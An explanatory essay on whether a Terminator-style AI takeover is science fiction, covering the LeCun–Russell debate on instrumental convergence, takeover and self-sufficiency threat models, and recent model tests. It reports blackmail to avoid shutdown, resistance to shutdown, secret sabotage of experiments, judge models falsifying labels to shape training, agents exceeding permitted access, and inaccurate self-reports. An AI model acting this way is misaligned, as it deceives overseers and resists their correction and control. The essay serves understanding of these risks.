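# The Terminator-style AI takeover: why critics call it science fiction, and the replies

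## What is the Terminator-style takeover scenario, and why is the comparison disputed?

An AI takeover is an outcome in which artificial intelligence (AI) systems gain decisive power over human affairs against people's wishes, whether or not anyone dies. The best-known depiction is in *The Terminator* (1984) and *Terminator 2: Judgment Day* (1991), two James Cameron films in which a military computer system named Skynet starts a nuclear war and then sends robots after the survivors. Journalists have long used the films as shorthand for the possible danger of advanced AI. Many AI researchers dislike the shorthand, including some who think the danger is real.

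The comparison returned to the news in September 2026. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, resigned and said that neither Anthropic nor his previous employer, OpenAI, was acting responsibly. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment science (the study of how to make AI systems pursue the aims people intend), then put the chance that AI causes human extinction within a decade above 10% (Franzen, 2026, *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*). On NPR's *Cineplexity* (2026), a radio segment about films, presenter Scott Detrow said he had been thinking about *The Terminator* for two years. His colleague Geoff Brumfiel, who covers science, found the uncertainty unnerving but was not convinced that the world was heading for the Terminator scenario yet.

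### The plot and the claims inside it

In the part of the plot that bears on AI, the United States government puts Skynet in charge of strategic defence and removes human decisions from it. Skynet learns quickly and becomes self-aware, and its operators panic and try to switch it off. It responds by firing missiles at Russia so that the Russian counterattack will destroy its enemies at home. Most of humanity dies. Skynet then builds machines, including the humanoid Terminators, to hunt the survivors. Time travel and gunfights fill most of the running time and have no counterpart in any serious account of AI risk.

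The picture bundles together five claims:

1. The machine has a motive to take over. Skynet wants to stay switched on.
2. It gains control of weapons or infrastructure. In the films it never has to steal this control, since the government hands it over.
3. It defeats the people who resist it.
4. It sustains itself, and builds its robots, without any help from people.
5. All this happens suddenly. Skynet goes online on August 4 and the missiles fly on August 29.

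Rejecting one part of the Terminator scenario does not refute the rest. If no machine can run a power station or a chip factory without human workers, the later part of the films is impossible, but an AI system might still gain power by getting people to do the work. A loss of human control that took thirty years would leave people no better off in the end than a sudden one. Some disasters don't require the machine to have a motive, because a person can supply one. Franzen is less afraid that AI will kill everyone than that some people will use it to oppress, hurt and kill others. In the films, Skynet eventually loses, and the human resistance has broken its defence grid by 2029, but most of humanity is already dead.

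In 2021 Stop Killer Robots, a group that campaigns against autonomous weapons, called the Terminator idea unlikely to become reality in the coming decades "if ever at all", according to TRT World's *Contemplating the impact*. But the group still worries about who, or what, controls weapons. It warns that giving machines the power to decide over life and death is an existential risk, meaning a threat to humanity's survival or long-term future.

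Evidence for one claim isn't evidence for the others either. In *Science fiction warned AI could end humanity*, Stone (2025) reports that Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning and founder of the AI safety organisation LawZero, describes experiments in which AI models resort to blackmail and worse to avoid a shutdown. Those experiments are relevant to an AI's motives, but they are not evidence that a machine could keep a power grid running.

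### Takeover, loss of control and extinction

The films also show several outcomes at once that need not happen together. Loss of control means people can no longer correct, redirect or stop AI systems, whether this happens suddenly or slowly. Extinction means every human dies. The researcher Ajeya Cotra defines a self-sufficient AI as AI systems together with the machines, power and factories that would let them survive and multiply if every human died.

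*The Matrix* (1999) depicts a takeover without extinction. Its machines took power long ago and keep people alive as a source of energy. (Brumfiel complained on air that this makes no thermodynamic sense.)

A sufficiently terrible weapon could cause human extinction without an AI takeover. In Stone's article, Bengio gives the example of a terrorist who uses an AI tool trained in virology to create a pandemic. If the pandemic killed everyone, the tool would have done what its user asked, and no AI system would have held power. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) argues that AI could become a source of existential risk without reaching human level. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) looks for ways that current kinds of AI could worsen dangers from known sources.

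People have already lost control of AI on a small scale, without a takeover. In July 2026 a large group of AI agents (systems that pursue a task over many steps by using tools such as a browser or a terminal) broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Brumfiel said on NPR that nobody had told them to do it; they broke in while pursuing a task. OpenAI, which ran the agents, reported in August that it had moved to contain them, so the loss of control was partial and temporary. It would be lasting if a program copied itself across the internet faster than anyone could delete it, but even that program might have no power over human affairs.

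The three outcomes are not fully independent. A takeover means loss of control, because people cannot stop AI systems that hold decisive power against their wishes, but loss of control can happen without a takeover. Self-sufficiency is a capacity rather than an event, and it matters most for what comes afterwards, because AI systems that killed everyone without it would eventually stop running.

### The quarrel over the label

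In 2017 Yann LeCun, who then ran Facebook's AI research laboratory, complained to The Verge that press articles about AI had always carried a picture of the Terminator. He was glad to see fewer of them, a remark The A.V. Club presented as a request in *Facebook's AI head wants us to stop worrying about Terminators*. LeCun mainly argued that AI was still far from posing such a threat. He said that its general intelligence was "not even close to a rat", and that teaching a program to master the board game Go was completely different from making intelligent robots that run around the streets. He granted that AI had real dangers, though none in the immediate or medium term.

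The part about intelligence has held up poorly. By the end of 2025, Stone had reported that leading models outperformed people on several cognitive tasks, including mathematics and coding. The part about robots needs separate evidence. LeCun later relied on a different argument, which doesn't depend on how capable AI is. In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), he argued that AI never had to evolve and so has no survival instinct to make it seek dominance.

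Kelsey Piper, a journalist who takes catastrophic AI risk seriously, also objected to this picture. In March 2021 Matthew Yglesias interviewed her on the podcast The Weeds, played a clip from *Terminator 2* and asked whether that was for real. She answered that AI risk doesn't look much like the film, and that science fiction had damaged work on the problem. She said people imagine robots that develop a deep loathing for humanity and come with guns, and of course they find it ridiculous. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and prominent writer on AI risk, had voiced the same irritation in 2018, saying that no sensible person on his side of the argument supposes that computers will spontaneously want to do unkind things to humans.

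The pseudonymous writer skluug quotes both conversations in a 2022 post on the Effective Altruism Forum and thinks Piper should simply have said yes. Skluug argues from two premises, that people may eventually create AI more powerful than themselves and that this AI may not share their goals. These premises make rogue AI a plausible film plot, and they are also why people worry about it in real life. Skluug therefore thinks it is misleading to tell the public that the film and the concern have nothing in common, and that doing so makes people feel stupid for having understood the basic point.

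The post by skluug is plainly right that Skynet does not hate anyone in the films, and the critics who say it does seem to have misremembered them. The speech about humanity as a disease comes from Agent Smith in *The Matrix*. In the first Terminator film, Skynet comes to see all people as a threat, and in the second it fights back when its operators try to shut it down. Both motives are examples of instrumental convergence, the claim that very different goals give a capable agent the same intermediate aims, such as staying in operation and gaining resources. No film can settle whether real AI systems would acquire such motives.

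skluug concedes the time travel and moves on to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. The films barely portray it. Their war is a fairly even fight in which the machines never do anything especially clever, presumably because there would be no film if people stood no chance. That is a real difference, but it hardly reassures: on this point the feared outcome is "worse than Terminator".

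A harder objection is that many researchers expect AI disasters to look different. The journalist Dylan Matthews wrote that an AI disaster would be creepier than the Terminator, drawing on two scenarios by the AI researcher Paul Christiano. Matthews thought the AI systems in the second scenario would gain influence by persuading people. Christiano replied that he had meant influence over resources in general, with control of the military as a central example, and that this scenario is more like *Terminator*. He thought Matthews had described the first scenario more accurately, so his correction supports skluug's case only for the second.

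skluug says that the views of Yudkowsky and Christiano together represent the field fairly well. But Christiano's first scenario is a slow one, in which people gradually lose the ability to steer society, and the film shows nothing like it. It is close to what later writers call gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence bit by bit as AI replaces them. In the survey behind *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), one AI expert named as the top misconception about catastrophic risk that it stems from rogue AI and not from slow structural harms to society. Another respondent thought the biggest risk was that people rule catastrophe out as impossible. The film is a fair picture of one family of worries, and a poor guide to the others.

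Yglesias took up skluug's argument in *The case for Terminator analogies*, published in his newsletter Slow Boring. He argued that the relevant part of the film is the nuclear war, which happens offscreen, not Schwarzenegger's android. He was responding in part to a BBC article in which Edward Grefenstette, then at Facebook, said the film's all-powerful AI was "not going to happen". The article also pointed out that AI was far from being able to control a body. Yglesias called this a red herring, since a computer can obviously fire a missile. He thought the debate should be about whether an AI system could learn as fast as the film's AI does and escape its makers' control.

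He also likes the films for their politics. In *Terminator 2* the heroine, Sarah Connor, tries to prevent Skynet by destroying the research that leads to it, and the third film reveals that she has only delayed it. Yglesias finds this realistic. Rival militaries will not give up AI while their adversaries keep it, so neither sabotage nor a ban in one country would hold, and somebody has to work out how to build such systems safely. (That conclusion goes beyond the plot. A treaty is a third possibility, and Yglesias gives it little time.)

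The reply to both writers concerns the audience more than the facts. Engineers and officials often decide within a minute whether an idea deserves their attention, and many were sceptical to begin with. If the first thing they hear is the name of an action film, they may conclude that the speaker's worry comes from it. The film is also misleading, because someone who pictures an android with a shotgun will think the danger lies in robot bodies and that banning robot soldiers would remove it. After objections of this kind, skluug withdrew the charge that rejecting the comparison is "fundamentally dishonest", but still held that a vivid image is better than none. Piper had instead offered a comparison with Philip Morris, the cigarette company, but it's unclear what image that would give a listener.

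There is little evidence on which message works. skluug cites the philosopher Toby Ord, who credits the asteroid films *Deep Impact* and *Armageddon* with helping to win support for asteroid defence, although Ord was not optimistic that this success could be repeated for other risks. More recent work weighs against skluug's view. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that campaigns about existential risk have not produced sustained mobilisation. They tested messages on 1,063 respondents and recommend talking about nearer harms, such as lost jobs and damage to mental health. Their findings have no bearing on how likely a takeover is.

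### Do such stories distract from present harms?

Critics also complain that these stories crowd out present risks, such as biased automated decisions, misinformation and deepfake pornography. In 2023 the editors of *Nature* told readers to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", which *Big bang, low bar* quotes and answers. Some of the experts interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* blamed fiction in particular. One of them said that vivid thought experiments about advanced AI are very easy to talk about, but that this doesn't mean the greatest risk lies there.

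*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) divides the distraction argument into two premises. The first is that talk of existential risk has certain effects, such as more hype, more investment and more prominence for technology executives. The second is that if the talk has those effects, it distracts from real harms. Both premises need support. ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for the investment, and it could also have caused the talk of extinction. Even if the talk did attract money, that would not show that anyone neglected present harms as a result. The paper accepts that some distraction is possible when the talk is very abstract, concerns only future systems and explicitly plays down what is happening now.

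Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the psychological version of the charge. They ran three online survey experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Participants read five news headlines with their opening lines, all about either the existential risks, the immediate risks or the benefits of AI. A control group read none. The headlines came from real articles, which ChatGPT had rewritten in the style of the *New York Times* so that only the content would differ.

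Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely those harms were within ten years, and how large their impact would be. The table gives the effect of reading the existential-risk headlines. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. With so many tests, a few will look significant by chance, so the last column gives P values adjusted for the number of tests.

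| What participants rated | Study | Scale | Effect | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harms | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause existential harms | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause existential harms | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
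| AI's capability to cause immediate harms | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Impact of immediate harms | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact of immediate harms | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |

If doomsday headlines distracted people from immediate harms, the figures for those harms should be negative, and one of the seven is. In Study 2, readers of those headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, which just misses the usual threshold for significance after adjustment. This is the paper's best evidence for distraction and deserves more attention than the title suggests. However, the drop did not recur in the larger Study 3, where the unadjusted P value (0.45) implies a 95% interval of roughly −0.2 to +0.4, which excludes a drop as large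 as the one in Study 2. The two studies did differ in some ways. Half of the Study 2 sample was British, and each participant rated one randomly chosen statement about immediate harms, while those in Study 3 rated them all.

Whichever headlines they had read, participants in Study 3 considered AI more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and thought immediate harms more likely. Fear of existential harms didn't reduce their concern about immediate ones. In the University of Zurich's announcement, Hoes said cautiously that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically" at the expense of alertness to present problems. She spoke more loosely on social media, where she called those risks "sci-fi doom". *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* accepts the finding but objects to that label.

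These experiments don't answer the critics' charge as it applies to institutions. A person can worry about two things at once, but a regulator with a fixed staff or a funder with a fixed budget has to choose between them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the risks of describing AI in human terms, makes this distinction. It treats Hoes and Gilardi's result as evidence against distraction in individuals, but leaves open the effect on funding, expertise and regulatory attention. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible. The experiments also used sober newspaper prose, not the Terminator pictures that LeCun had complained about.

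## Would an AI want to take over?

Skynet fights back because it wants to stay switched on. In *Don't Fear the Terminator*, which he wrote in 2019 with the neuroscientist Tony Zador, LeCun argued that a real AI system would have no such wish. The argument has four steps:

1. Intelligence is the ability to acquire knowledge and skills and apply them in pursuit of a goal. It does not supply the goal.
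2. In animals, natural selection supplied the goals. Survival became an instinct, and among our primate ancestors intelligence also helped individuals to dominate others and so to reproduce.
3. AI systems never went through natural selection, so they have no survival instinct, and their intelligence can serve whatever goals people set.
4. An AI will therefore not try to dominate people unless somebody builds that drive into it.

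LeCun and Zador drew their evidence from animals. Female Asian elephants live in close cooperative groups without clear dominance hierarchies, while the males often fight for dominance. Female orangutans don't seek dominance either, although males sometimes fight over them. Males and females of the same species are presumably about equally intelligent, so something other than intelligence must explain the difference. LeCun and Zador pointed to testosterone. They still expected people to turn AI into weapons, and could even imagine a world war fought by superintelligent robots, but with people in command.

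Intelligence alone does not make a machine want to rule, but that desire could have other sources. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn from vast amounts of human writing, in which people plead for their lives, guard their positions and take revenge. A model could pick up those patterns without having evolved, much as it picks up grammar.

In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), a discussion of AI in science, LeCun says that machines will at some point match human intelligence in every domain, but he still expects people to stay in charge. He expects AI to remain a tool "for a long time", something like a staff of research assistants. Even if the assistants are cleverer than the scientists, "we will still be their boss", because people use these tools to help themselves and will go on deciding what the tools work on. That explains why people would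 want to stay in charge, but not what would keep a cleverer assistant obedient.

He also thinks that pure language models cannot plan properly. He is working on systems that use a model of the world to predict the results of their actions. Given a target state, such a system would search for a sequence of actions that leads there. This would be the kind of machine that worried his critics in 2019.

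### The robot that fetches coffee

Those critics relied on instrumental convergence. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro made the case for it in 2008, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave it its usual wording in 2012. Bostrom argued that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue certain intermediate goals, because achieving them raises an agent's chance of success across a wide range of final goals and situations. The obvious example is staying in operation, since a machine cannot finish its task if it is switched off and so has a reason to stay on.

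Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, put this to LeCun in the comments on LeCun's post about the article. He described a toy Markov decision process, a mathematical model in which an agent chooses actions, moves between states and collects rewards. In his example, a robot is rewarded only for fetching coffee. There is some chance, however small, that a person will switch the robot off first, and the robot has a button that switches off the person. The best plan in this model always includes pressing the button, and Russell pointed out that he had put in no hatred, desire for power or survival instinct.

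Suppose delivering the coffee is worth 1, and let p be the chance that the person switches the robot off before it delivers. Leaving the person alone is worth 1 − p on average. Pressing the button is worth 1, so pressing is better whenever p is above zero.

Two more terms make room for the objections that followed. Let q be the chance that pressing the button provokes other people into stopping the robot. Let c be a penalty for harming people, which the designers write into the robot's objective (the quantity it tries to maximise). Pressing is now worth 1 − q − c, and the robot presses only if

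p > q + c.

Russell's example sets q and c to zero. Zador thought q would be large, and LeCun thought any sane designer would make c large.

Zador argued that killing people is dangerous for any robot that isn't omnipotent, since they may retaliate or build other robots to protect themselves. An omnipotent robot, he added, would have other options, such as putting an impenetrable force field around its off switch. Russell replied that a robot nobody can switch off is one of the things he is trying to avoid. They were partly arguing about different outcomes, since Zador was asking whether the robot would kill anyone and Russell was asking about loss of control, or whether people could still stop it. Fear of retaliation is a poor safeguard in the long run, because retaliation presumably becomes less of a threat as the machine becomes more capable.

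### Could designers simply add the brakes?

LeCun said he understood the coffee argument but thought it relevant only in a fantasy world where people clever enough to build superintelligent machines are stupid enough to give them moronic objectives. He argued that the robot's reason to preserve itself disappears once it has delivered the coffee, so anyone can then turn it off. Designers would also put safeguard terms into the objective, he said, and add more if the machine behaved badly in unexpected ways. If that failed, the machine would still be vulnerable to physical attack, and a second machine built solely to neutralise it would win, given similar computing resources. He compared Russell's warning to saying that cars without brakes will kill people, when nobody would leave out the brakes.

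The point about delivery is a good one for tasks that end, but it helps less with a machine told to keep a business profitable, because that job is never finished.

In their argument about safeguards, LeCun and Russell drew different lessons from Facebook, where LeCun worked. LeCun said that the company had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier, and had more recently stopped using time spent in the app as a criterion. He saw this as normal engineering, in which people correct side effects as they appear. Russell took the same history as proof of his own point, because clever people had put the wrong objective into a system that reached billions of users and changed it only after it had done damage. He wanted researchers to abandon the standard method of giving machines a fixed objective in advance, and to build machines that are uncertain about what people want and so leave alone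 whatever might matter to them.

The two men agreed on more than their tone suggests. LeCun thought both would accept that nobody can foresee every consequence of a fixed set of incentives, so people must be able to update a machine's objective and must do so when harm emerges. He thought they disagreed about the risk of accidentally building a machine that was powerful, badly designed and "(somehow) un-modifiable".

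Instrumental convergence is one explanation for that "somehow". A system that pursues an objective has a reason to prevent people from changing that objective, because the changed system would pursue something else. Designers can repair the objective later only if the system allows it, so they have to get at least that part right at the start. LeCun could answer that they should write this into the objective too, and perhaps they can. But the system's safety would then depend on one term that, unlike a car's brakes, nobody could correct later.

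Bengio, trying to mediate, suggested that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9% chance of solving the problem, while Russell would not accept the remaining risk when the stakes were existential. Bengio also worried about people who would leave out the safeguards through stupidity or greed. The comparison with brakes doesn't account for such people, and LeCun never really addressed that problem.

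LeCun also argued that no AI system of the time was autonomous. He said they were arguing about "the sex of angels" until somebody had the beginnings of a design for an autonomous system. That was fair in 2019, but companies now sell AI agents that work through long tasks with little supervision, so the argument has become practical.

### What instrumental convergence leaves open

Philosophers have since criticized the thesis on different grounds. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, accepts that power would help agents with many different goals but denies that they would therefore pursue it. Money would help him with many of his goals, yet he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. In the terms used above, he has a large c. Agents can also pursue some power without pursuing all of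 it. Most people want a salary, but very few want to rule the world. Thorstad argues that for the thesis to support a forecast of catastrophe, its defenders would have to show that many agents would seek power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity, and he finds no argument that shows this.

Thorstad (2026) makes a related point about shutdown in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*. He observes that an existential catastrophe would badly set back a great many goals, so an agent with any of those goals has a reason to accept being switched off if its actions are about to cause one. Anyone who concludes that the agent would resist anyway has to assume that it cares little about human welfare, or that something else outweighs it, and neither assumption follows from the usefulness of survival.

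Gallow, another philosopher, goes further and questions the coffee robot's motive. *The Veto Variable* (2026) reports that Gallow asked how an agent with randomly selected desires would choose. Such an agent shows some bias towards keeping its current desires and towards choices that leave it more options later. It shows no bias towards its own survival, and Gallow would not give "better than even odds" that it would choose to survive.

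This seriously weakens the claim that almost any goal would make an AI want to take over. It matters less for the systems that companies build, since nobody picks their goals at random. Developers train agents to complete tasks, and an agent usually has to be running to complete one. But developers can also train agents to stop when told, so their training matters more than the full range of possible goals.

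Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, takes a middle position. He finds "at least an element of truth" in the claim that power is a convergent goal, but doubts that it predicts much, because one often cannot tell which of two options gives an agent more power without knowing the agent's goals. He finds the claim more predictive for agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power. No present system has such a chance, so the behavior of present systems offers little reassurance about ones that would.

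Even in its strongest form, the instrumental convergence thesis is conditional. It does not show that an AI system has long-term goals, and a program that answers a question and stops has little need for them. Nor does it show that takeover is the easiest way to achieve a goal, when asking, paying or waiting might work. And it cannot show that training produces an agent with such goals. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) sensibly concludes that such criticisms do not remove the safety concern but "change the empirical burden", which means that someone has to examine what trained systems do.

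Russell once imagined a superintelligent system that, told to cure cancer as fast as possible, gives everyone tumours so that it can run more trials. In a brief test, Thorstad put the case to GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, and it refused on moral grounds. He also notes that the standard examples of goals going wrong in training involve very simple systems, such as a game-playing agent that learned to collect keys when it should have been opening chests. A language model can explain why that would be a mistake. His examples show that modern models understand what people mean, which makes Russell's cancer story less likely. But what a chatbot says it would do is weak evidence of what an agent does once it has tools and a task, and researchers have tested agents directly.

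### What models have done in tests

In the best-known test, from 2025, Anthropic gave its model Claude Opus 4 access to fictional emails. The emails showed that a supervisor planned to shut the model down at five o'clock and was having an affair. In most runs, the model threatened to expose the affair unless the shutdown was cancelled. Other companies' models behaved similarly. Fortune (2025) reported blackmail rates of 96% for Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, 80% for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta, and 79% for DeepSeek-R1.

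Those numbers look terrible, but they come from one contrived situation and don't estimate how often a model would blackmail anybody in an ordinary office. The emails supplied both the threat and the means of blackmail, and a model trained on a lot of fiction might well recognise the plot.

Thorstad describes in detail a plainer test by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues. They asked thirteen models to work through a list of maths problems. Partway through, they warned each model that asking for the next problem would trigger a script to shut it down. A model counted as resisting if it still answered later problems. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted between 88% and 95% of the time.

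This is close to the coffee robot example, because the models had a task that shutdown would interrupt. Schlatter and colleagues then added an instruction to comply with shutdown, which cut resistance to 0% in GPT-5 and 2% in o3, but only to 72% in Grok 4. When they made clear that shutdown came before the current task, Grok 4 still resisted 67% of the time. Its resistance fell to 2% only after they said that shutdown took priority over every other instruction.

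Thorstad is unimpressed, and several of his objections are good. This was one study of one task, nothing harmful depended on the outcome, and most of the persistent resistance came from a single model. He also cites a follow-up by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, in which resistance disappeared once the team told three leading models exactly how to comply with the shutdown request. It also disappeared when the team told the models they were being shut down so that they could be wiped out and replaced with a more capable system.

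That last result is the most informative one for LeCun's argument. If the models had been trying to preserve themselves, telling them they would be erased should have made them resist more. They seem to have been trying to finish their work under confusing instructions. So the result supports LeCun's point about instinct, and it also suggests that a safeguard can work if someone states it clearly enough. Still, a system carried on after a warning that it was about to be shut down, because it had maths problems to finish.

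Later tests found models acting on motives that neither side had discussed much in 2019. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, put leading models into simulated jobs. In one scenario, the model was a research agent at an AI company. Its team had decided to remove a capacity from another model, and the agent had already objected that this would harm the other model's welfare. An AI auditor ran the scenario 20 times with each of 12 models, and another model classified the results.

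Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro intervened without permission in 19 of its 20 runs. In 11 of those, it secretly undermined the experiment while presenting it as legitimate. Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, made one secret intervention, and the other ten models made no secret interventions in 200 runs. Open defiance was more common. Claude Opus 4.6 blocked or changed the work without authorisation in 13 runs and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 11, but both told the team what they had done.

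Critics can object that the set-up produced the behaviour, and Lynch and colleagues concede much of this. They looked for failures and adjusted the scenarios until they found some, often with details tailored to particular models, so they warn against ranking models by these rates. Gemini 3.1 Pro's output also mentioned in 12 of 20 runs that the model might be in a test. The model secretly sabotaged the work in 7 of those 12 runs and in 4 of the other 8, a difference that could easily be chance with so few runs.

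A second experiment by the same team meets the objection better, because it changed only one thing at a time. The researchers asked models to judge transcripts in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 had refused an operator's instruction on ethical grounds, such as an instruction to help with a system for surveilling citizens. The judge only had to say whether the model in the transcript had followed its instructions, which it plainly had not. In one version of the prompt, the researchers said that developers would use transcripts marked non-compliant to train such behaviour out of future models. In another, they said this about transcripts marked compliant.

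A judge that cared only about accuracy would have given the same answer regardless of its effect on training. Claude Mythos Preview gave the false answer in 85.6% of calls when the truth would have trained the refusals away, and in 16.7% when the consequence was reversed. For Claude Opus 4.8 the figures were 74.4% and 3.3%. GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K2.6 gave false answers in between 1% and 15% of calls when the truthful label threatened the refusals. This doesn't show that they are more honest, because the transcripts concerned values that Claude models hold especially strongly. Stricter definitions greatly reduced the number of false answers. Giving the judges an explicit option to decline also helped, although several still gave false answers.

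These judges were trying to influence how developers would train other models, and perhaps their own successors. That resembles protecting one's present goals, one of the aims that instrumental convergence predicts. Yet the motive was apparently moral, since the models were defending the right to refuse to help with surveillance, and many readers will sympathise. LeCun and Zador assumed that a machine without animal instincts would serve the goals people set for it. Here the developers had apparently given a model values, and it used them as a reason to mislead the people it was working for.

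Some cases happened outside simulations. Lynch and colleagues mention a volunteer who declined to include an agent's code in matplotlib, a widely used software library. The agent then published a personal attack on him to pressure him into changing his mind. The evaluation organisation METR concluded that the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 seemed mainly to be trying to find out how their test was scored. In both cases, the agents appear to have pursued a task too zealously.

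### OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra

Zeal also led OpenAI to cancel a product. In September 2026 the company launched GPT-6 Astra as its most aligned model. Drawing on the Hugging Face break-in, it had built a new test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its permitted target. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. That looked like a success for LeCun's method of noticing a fault and fixing it. Six days after the launch, the company revised its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) to say that observing no failures did not establish reliability across settings.

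On September 28, OpenAI said it had dropped its plan to release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that the new model was more deceptive than its predecessor. In some tests it gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done, and it tended to go beyond the work it was allowed to do without checking first. Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* adds that it did worse in two unnamed safety evaluations. Outsiders cannot tell how large the decline was without seeing the tests.

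The decline came from a trade-off. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model had improved on "laziness", the tendency to give up when a task gets hard. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* explains that the company had to choose between making the model more persistent and making sure that it stayed within its authority. The comparison with car brakes is too simple because customers want an agent that keeps going when it meets an obstacle, and a person's objection is one more obstacle to completing the task. Thorstad likewise argues that technical methods for making agents accept shutdown greatly reduce performance, and he doubts that the loss is always worthwhile. A company may share these doubts for a worse reason, namely pressure from competitors.

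OpenAI did hold back this time, and it deserves credit for that. Its next release partly fixed the problems. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published in November, found that GPT-6.2 Astra did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, a finding the blogger thezvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. However, the new model was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports. It also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, which makes the good results harder to trust.

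LeCun and Zador were probably right that AI has no survival instinct, but that does not settle whether an AI would want to take over. Models ignored a shutdown warning to finish a task and deceived their operators because of a moral conviction, and neither behaviour requires such an instinct. That is still far from wanting to rule. No model in these tests showed a lasting plan to gain power over people, and clear instructions removed most of the resistance to shutdown. To want to take over, a system would need goals that outlast any single assignment, and would have to care about them more than about anything its developers had taught it to respect. Nobody has shown that training will produce such a system, but LeCun's argument from evolution gives no reason to think that it can't.

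## What would an AI need to keep running without people?

An AI system would need electricity and working chips to pursue any goal, and people supply both. Skynet kills most of those people and then runs for three decades without them. Critics of the takeover scenario have a good case against this part of the plot.

The objection would not apply to self-sufficient AI, which Cotra proposed in January 2026 as a clearer milestone than artificial general intelligence (AGI). Some people had already called Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 AGI. To pass Cotra's test, a population of AI systems would have to be able to keep copying itself indefinitely after every human had died, with robots to maintain the industry that makes and powers its chips.

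To keep running, such a population would first have to repair and eventually replace everything that wears out. It would also have to grow. Cotra expects it could begin by making its software more efficient, so that more copies fit on the same chips. Once those gains ran out, it would need more chips, buildings and power stations. In the long run it would have to find new raw materials when the old ones ran short, cope with pollution from its factories, and protect itself against rare dangers such as geomagnetic storms, which can damage power grids. She thinks this would take science far beyond what people know today.

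Her test is stricter than a takeover requires because it includes growth. A fixed number of AI systems that could maintain themselves for a thousand years would fail it, even if they had killed everyone.

Ability alone would not be enough to pass, either. If people still ran the power stations on the day they died, an AI that knew how to run them through robots would have to build the robots while the grid was failing. Cotra thinks companies will automate such work quickly, because automation would let them make AI equipment faster and more cheaply. She doubts that regulation, habit or physical bottlenecks would delay them for more than a couple of years once the technology works.

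### From the quartz mine to the data centre

An AI would first need electricity, since a data centre that loses the grid has only its batteries and the fuel for its generators. In 2024, 76 million people worldwide worked in energy, according to the International Energy Agency (IEA)'s *Energy employment has surged, but growing skills shortages threaten future momentum* (2025). Of these, 22.6 million worked in electricity generation, transmission, distribution and storage (Balkan Green Energy News, *IEA, Employment in the energy sector is growing twice as fast*). More than half of all energy workers have what the IEA calls applied technical roles. They include electricians, pipefitters and the people who repair power lines, and the industry is already short of them.

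These workers serve everybody, and AI uses only a small part of what they produce. Data centres of all kinds used roughly 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024, and 1.5% of 22.6 million workers is about 340,000. But the number of workers needed doesn't fall in proportion to the electricity used. A power station needs a crew whether it supplies a city or a single data centre, and the crew needs spare parts from factories that stay open because they have thousands of other customers. Electricity alone could therefore require well over 340,000 people. It could require fewer if an AI needed only one data centre with its own power plant.

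In the data centre, nearly all the electricity turns into heat, and the machines shut down if pumps, chillers and fans stop removing it. Technicians maintain this equipment, test the backup generators and replace failed drives and power supplies. Software can move work off a broken server, but it can't replace the server.

Replacements depend on one of the most complicated supply chains ever created, according to AI Impacts, a group that studies the long-term effects of AI. Each step has only a few important companies, in different parts of the world. Much of what their engineers know is unwritten. They pass it on through apprenticeship, and other organisations have found it hard to copy.

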